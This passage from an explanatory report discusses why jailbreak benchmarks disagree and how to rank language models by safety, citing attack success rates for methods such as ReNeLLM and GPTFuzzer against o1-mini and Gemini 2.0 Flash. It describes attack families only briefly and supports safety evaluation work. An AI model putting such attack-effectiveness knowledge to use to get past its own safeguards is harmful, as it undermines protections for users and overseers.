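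Differences in the requests may explain part of this. Security Cube's main test uses HarmBench, while Chen and colleagues selected 342 requests from several datasets and sorted them into categories drawn partly from Chinese regulations, including a category for political risk. The judges and attack settings may also differ. Testing one reference model on both benchmarks is a good way to show that they disagree, but it isn't enough to convert scores from one to the other. That would take several reference models and a separate comparison for each attack.

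### Rankings within one attack family

Readers who only need to know which of several models is safest can compare rankings instead of rates. A ranking stays the same when something raises or lowers every model's score together, such as a judge that is equally strict with all of them. FAR.AI found that other ways of estimating the cost of a jailbreak changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models.

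Ranking models on a single attack family removes the effect of the weights between families, but not the differences between attacks within that family. ReNeLLM and GPTFuzzer could both belong to a broad narrative family, since ReNeLLM builds scenarios and GPTFuzzer varies hand-written templates. In the results from Xu and colleagues, ReNeLLM has an ASR of 68.5 percent against OpenAI's o1-mini and 27 percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while GPTFuzzer has an ASR of 9 percent against o1-mini and 64 percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash. If one benchmark used only ReNeLLM to represent narrative attacks and another used only GPTFuzzer, they would rank the two models in opposite order.

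A ranking is most reliable when one model does better on every attack. In the same results, o1-mini had a lower ASR than GPT-3.5 on all 13 attacks, so it ranks ahead however the attacks are weighted.
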